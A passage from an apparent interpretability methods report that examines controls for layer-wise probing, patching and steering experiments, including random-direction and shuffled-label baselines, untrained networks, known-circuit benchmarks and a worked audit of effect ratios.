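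The comparison with random directions favors the concept vectors. Zou and colleagues chose the layer and strength that worked best for concepts, then kept the 300 concepts with the highest accuracy on separate prompts. They did not select among the random directions. An average concept would probably have scored lower than the 300 they kept.

When Llama named a position after a random injection, it was right about 27% of the time (6.71/24.90), compared with 25% for Qwen and 10% for guessing. These results come from only 30 sets of tokens, but they suggest that a random direction can leave some information about its position. The study used one layer per model, so it shows how much direction matters but not how sensitivity varies across layers.

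Directions with equal norms can still produce edits of different sizes, because some interventions erase the residual stream's component along a direction, and the size of that component varies between directions. In Qwen3-8B, Eftekharizadeh found that erasing the component along the control directions removed 1.5 to 3.5 times as much as erasing it along the tested direction. In Llama-3.2-1B, replacing the component along the tested direction made a change about 3 times as large as one control and 12 times as large as the other. That was the only result in the study to meet the standard's main criterion, and the larger edit could explain it. Researchers should therefore record the size of the change each intervention makes.

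Gradients estimate sensitivity with less computation, but they describe only very small changes. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) tested this in a small transformer. For large interventions, the gradient estimates explained 82% of the variance in the measured effects. Multiplying all the estimates by one fitted number raised this to 96%, and eight test interventions were enough to reach about 95%. A single multiplier doesn't change where the depth profile peaks, so most of the error in this network did not distort the profile. A network whose layers saturate by different amounts would need a separate correction for each layer.

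### Random components of the same layer and kind

When the claim concerns a set of attention heads or MLPs, the equivalent control is a random set with the same number of heads and MLPs in each layer. This tests whether other components at those depths would have the same effect.

Zou and colleagues used a similar control for 32 middle-layer heads that influence whether a model reports a change. They drew random heads from the same range of layers. Copying the selected heads' outputs between runs had a clearly larger effect than copying the random heads'. They also widened the search in Gemma to check that the choice of layers had not determined the result. The added early layers contained 56% of the candidate heads, so a random choice of 32 would have included about 18 from those layers. The two searches selected 5 and 2 from them.

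Comparing selected heads with random heads from the same layer can show that some heads in layer 20 matter more than their neighbors, but not that layer 20 matters more than layer 10. The intervention on the random heads also has to be as good as the one on the selected heads, because Wang and Veitch showed that optimized edits worked at many random heads.

The result can also depend on the output score. Eftekharizadeh found that 24 of 476 components in Qwen3-1.7B recovered 91% of a hint's effect on the answer, 2.85 times as much as random components matched by layer and kind. That score used a single token position. When Eftekharizadeh summed the score over the full sequence, the ratio fell to 1.28, and one random component reproduced 104% of the full effect.

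Eftekharizadeh treats the pathway as real and concludes that the summed score is a poor way to find it. This is plausible because the sum includes changes at many tokens that have little to do with the answer. But the main evidence for a concentrated pathway is the ratio of 2.85, which comes from only 35 examples. It is safer to conclude that these components have an unusually large effect on one token's score.

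Patching also needs a matched control source. Eftekharizadeh copied states from the run in which a model answered into the run in which it explained the answer. This moved the explanation score by 0.194, on a scale where 1 is the effect of changing which option the expert endorsed. Copying states from a run with a different endorsement moved the score by 0.189, so nearly all of the effect was unrelated to which option the expert endorsed. Eftekharizadeh traced the effect to misaligned token positions. With the positions aligned, the difference between the two sources was −0.0017, with a 95% interval of −0.041 to 0.022.

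### Shuffled labels and untrained networks

A direction learned from data can have a larger effect than a random one even if the labels used to fit it are meaningless, because fitting finds directions along which real activations vary. To test for this, researchers shuffle the labels, fit the direction again and repeat the intervention. This extends the idea behind control tasks from probing to causal experiments.

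A shuffled-label control changed the conclusion about Llama-3.2-3B. Eftekharizadeh fitted directions that predicted which option an expert had endorsed, and these directions explained 95% of the variation in activations between matched prompts. Erasing the relevant direction moved the explanation score 0.28% as much as changing the endorsement did. This was a larger shift than erasing a random direction matched to the activations' natural variation produced. But directions fitted to shuffled labels reproduced 61–76% of the erasure effect, with edits of similar size.

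Most of the effect was therefore not specific to the correct labels. The direction may still matter, because the shuffled directions also came from real differences between prompts that named different options, and erasing them could remove some information about the options. This makes shuffled labels a strict control for which option a direction represents, but a poor estimate of what an arbitrary disturbance would do.

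A different baseline comes from repeating the whole measurement on an untrained network with the same architecture and tokenizer but random weights. If a probe still succeeds, the property is readable from the input or from random combinations of it, so the probe's accuracy on the trained network is not evidence that training produced a representation of the property. Suppose a trained network's probe accuracies at four depths are 0.70, 0.85, 0.95 and 0.90, and an untrained network's are 0.68, 0.72, 0.70 and 0.66. The differences are 0.02, 0.13, 0.25 and 0.24, so the apparent peak at the third depth becomes a plateau over the last two.

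Untrained networks can also reveal the forced end points of a patching curve, which don't depend on the weights, but not artifacts that arise through training. In GPT-2 XL, for example, much of the growth in activation size comes from the trained weights. An untrained network may not show that growth, so a peak that disappears in it could still be an artifact of scale in the trained model. Shuffling the values within each trained weight matrix preserves their sizes, but it can produce activations unlike those of either the trained or the untrained network. An untrained model has no refusals or factual answers to change, which limits its use in steering experiments.

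### Error bars on the peak

Error bars on each layer's score don't show how certain the peak's position is, because the scores usually come from the same prompts. Researchers can instead resample the prompts many times, recompute the entire curve each time and record which layer scores highest. If layer 12 scores highest in 55% of the samples and layer 14 in 40%, the result is a range that includes both. If the calculation includes a random-direction control, they should resample the random directions too.

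Resampling can also identify unstable components. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that some connections between components had positive scores in one sample of a task and negative scores in another. One team kept only connections whose scores had a consistent sign, and combined this filter with two other changes. Its circuits were among the closest to the full model's behavior on most of the tasks it entered. On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1-8B, however, their average distance from the full model was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for a basic method. Because the team combined the changes, we can't tell how much the filter helped or harmed.

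Interventions, like probes, need separate data for choosing a layer and for testing it. In Llama-3.2-1B, Eftekharizadeh found an erasure effect of 0.0018 on the examples used to choose the layer, with an interval that excluded zero (0.0003 to 0.0035). On the test examples, the effect was −0.0006 and the interval included zero (−0.0013 to 0.0001).

None of this removes a false peak caused by unequal sensitivity.

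### Agreement between methods with different biases

Agreement between methods is useful when they are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. Later layers don't affect a probe's result, but a probe can miss information stored in a format it can't decode. Ablation is measured after the later layers have run, so it can miss a component if those layers compensate for its loss. If probe accuracy and patching effects both rise at layer 12, neither limitation easily explains both results.

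A narrower check is to compare two versions of one method. Erramilli ablated groups of attention heads that help GPT-2 small complete sentences about two people, replacing their outputs with either zeros or averages. Some of these heads copy the correct name, others provide a backup, and others suppress names that earlier heads have copied. In both versions, the interaction between the copying and suppressing heads was larger than the other two pairwise interactions. The replacement value is therefore an unlikely cause of the ranking, but both versions still depend on ablation.

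A disagreement between decoding and steering may be a real result. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) studied models that receive a proposed answer from an external source. In Llama, they could decode a direction for whether the model had verified the answer, but steering along it left the decision effectively unchanged. In Gemma, steering along the corresponding direction did change the decision. Decoding alone would have made the two models look more alike than they were. Llama may still use the information through a different direction or layer, so researchers would need to test others before concluding that it doesn't.

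### Tests with a known answer

All of these controls compare one measurement with another. A more direct test is to apply a method to a network whose mechanism is already known.

Erramilli used Tracr, a compiler that converts short programs into transformer weights, to build detectors for the letter A followed by B. A sum of separate contributions described the computation perfectly when the coordinates included the finished detector, but it explained about half of the detector's variation when the coordinates were just "the previous letter is A" and "the current letter is B". Adding the product of these two coordinates restored a perfect fit. The program was the same in both cases, so whether a computation looks local can depend on the researcher's choice of coordinates.

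Ablation produced an artifact in the same programs. One detector used separate coordinates for "true" and "false", and exactly one of them was normally active. Setting both to zero created a state that never occurs when the program runs normally, and the output was then worse than a constant guess.

Erramilli also planted four effects among 64 artificial components. Two of the effects required a pair of components to change together. Methods that scored each component independently explained less than half the variance in new interventions, while a method that included pairs recovered the planted effects almost perfectly. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) warns that, in real networks, accurate estimates for individual components do not guarantee a faithful circuit when researchers intervene on those components together.

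Compiled networks are unusual because most of their weights and activations are zero. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained 86 more realistic small transformers to follow known circuits. During training, they swapped internal states between inputs and penalized the network if its output didn't change as expected from the circuit. They also penalized output changes caused by swapping the states of components outside the circuit. Each layer of a compiled program corresponded to the same layer of the trained network, so the correct depth was known.

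On 16 of these networks, the best methods were an automated search that patches connections one by one and a version of attribution patching that averages slopes over several points. Ordinary attribution patching did poorly. Gupta and colleagues found that the networks had very small gradients, possibly because training had continued until every swap gave the right output. The way the benchmark was built may have put gradient methods at a disadvantage. Zeroing components outside the circuits affected the output, but replacing them with averages did not. Zeroing may be unreliable, or the known circuits may not be complete.

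In *MIB*, Mueller and colleagues used one network whose circuit is known, alongside ordinary language models whose circuits are not. For the known circuit, they used AUROC to measure how well the rankings separated real connections from false ones. For GPT-2 small, they kept the top-ranked connections, replaced the rest with values from another prompt, and measured how far the resulting behavior was from the full model's, averaged over different circuit sizes.

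| Method | Known circuit, AUROC (1 is best) | GPT-2 small, distance (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching of single connections | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching, slopes averaged over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Similarity between connected components' vectors | 0.71 | 0.42 |

Exact patching gave the best result on GPT-2 but did worse than random scores on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons for the poor result: they ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, and effects measured separately may not predict the effect of changing many connections together. The table shows that a method can be good at reproducing a model's behavior and bad at finding the intended circuit. It includes only one network with a known circuit, so it can't establish a general ranking of methods.

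*MIB* also tests whether methods can find a variable, such as the position of the correct answer, in the residual stream. On science questions in Gemma-2-2B, a method that learns new directions found the answer variable with an average accuracy of 88% across layers and 94% at its best layer. A method that selects from existing coordinates averaged 82% but reached 99% at its best layer. Which method is better depends on whether researchers compare average or best-layer accuracy. A high score shows that an intervention works at a layer, but the variable may also be present at other layers or originate elsewhere.

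Planted data can provide a known location inside a full language model. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) summarizes two benchmarks by Chang and colleagues. In one, researchers write a new text into a chosen set of weights and test whether localization methods find those weights, though ordinary training may store text differently. In the other, they remove the neurons that a method associates with a text the model has already memorized. The methods could find neurons that contributed to memorization, but removing them often damaged the model's memory of other texts.

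Success on these tests transfers only partly to large models. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports that no established method yields provably correct circuits for real-world transformers. In the paper's attempt to train networks on 30 more compiled programs, only 8 passed the accuracy check, so such benchmarks may favor mechanisms that are easy to impose.

The small networks also have few layers; the *InterpBench* network for sentences about two people has six. If the residual stream grew by 4.5% per layer, as in GPT-2 XL, it would grow by a factor of only 1.3 over six layers, compared with 8.3 over GPT-2 XL's 48. A method could therefore pass this test and still badly distort depth profiles in a large model. A better test would plant equal effects at many layers of the large model and check whether the method gives a flat curve.

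### A worked audit

In a hypothetical example, researchers add a concept vector at four layers of a network and measure how much it raises the logit of a related word. They then add random vectors of the same norm and record how much the logit typically changes.

| Layer | Concept effect | Random effect | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 4 | 0.9 |
| 12 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 6 | 2.0 |
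| 18 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3 | 2.0 |
| 24 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |

The raw effect peaks at layer 24. Dividing by the random effect moves the peak to layer 12. Subtracting the random effect instead gives a plateau from layer 12 onward.

Division is appropriate if sensitivity multiplies the concept's effect, as in the simplified formula at the start of this report. Subtraction is appropriate if any disturbance adds a fixed amount to the score, as when patching in noise restores some correct answers. Researchers should decide which they expect before seeing the curves.

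If each random effect could be wrong by 0.1, the ratio could be from 3 to 6 at layer 6 and from 4.8 to 8 at layer 12. These ranges overlap, so the audit isn't enough to rank the two layers confidently. At layer 24 the ratio would be between 1.9 and 2.1, so it is much safer to conclude that the ratio is lower there.

### What the division assumes

For a small intervention, we can calculate what the ratio measures. Let g be the slope of the output score with respect to the residual stream, r the length of the added vector, d the number of coordinates and θ the angle between the concept vector and g. Then

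concept effect = r ‖g‖ cos θ

typical random effect = r ‖g‖ / √d

ratio = √d cos θ

The division cancels the layer's overall sensitivity, ‖g‖, so the ratio measures only how well the concept vector aligns with the directions that affect the score. With 4,096 coordinates, √d is 64, so a ratio of 6 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.09. The peak at layer 12 therefore means that the concept vector is best aligned there, not that layer 12 contributes the most. Because the researchers supplied the vector, the experiment also can't show that the model writes the concept at that layer.

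Alignment can also change for reasons unrelated to the concept. Fernando and Guitchounts's measurements imply that in Llama 3.1 8B, more of a random vector's length has little effect in early layers, which can make any learned direction look special there by comparison. Zou and colleagues found that even among concept vectors of equal relative length, those for concepts the models located more accurately changed the relevant attention scores 1.8 to 5.3 times as much, mainly because the heads' queries aligned better with the changes those vectors caused.

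Vectors for unrelated concepts, made by the same procedure and scaled to the same length, may be a fairer comparison. Suppose their effects on the same logit in the invented network are 0.6, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0. The original concept then has twice the effect of the others at every layer, and the peak at layer 12 disappears. But if some of the other concepts are related to the scored word, this control will also remove part of the effect that researchers want to measure.

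No single denominator is correct for every claim, so researchers should publish the raw effects and each control's effects alongside any ratio. The table lists the main artifacts, the symptoms that suggest them and the controls that test for them.

| Artifact | Symptom | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Activation size changes with depth | Late layers tolerate more noise or need larger steering coefficients | RMS rescaling and a range of strengths |
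| Later layers amplify any disturbance | Random directions produce a similar curve | Sensitivity profile with norm-matched random directions |
| Later layers amplify learned directions more than random ones | Unrelated concepts produce a similar curve | Unrelated-concept and shuffled-label directions |
| Directions of equal length make unequal edits | The tested direction changes the state more than the control does | Record of the actual change |
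| Any component at that depth matters | Random heads from the same layers do nearly as well | Components matched by layer and kind, with equally good edits |
| The input or architecture supplies the signal | High scores at layer 0 or without training | Layer-0 probe and untrained network |
| The probe memorizes its labels | High accuracy on arbitrary labels | Control tasks |
| The patch is faulty | Restoring every difference fails to restore the output | Identity patch |
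| Datasets contain different kinds of token | One token type produces most of the effect | Mixture matching |
| The peak is unstable | The top layer changes with the prompts | Resampling and separate test data |
| One method is biased toward certain depths | Another method gives a different peak | Methods with different biases and known-answer tests |
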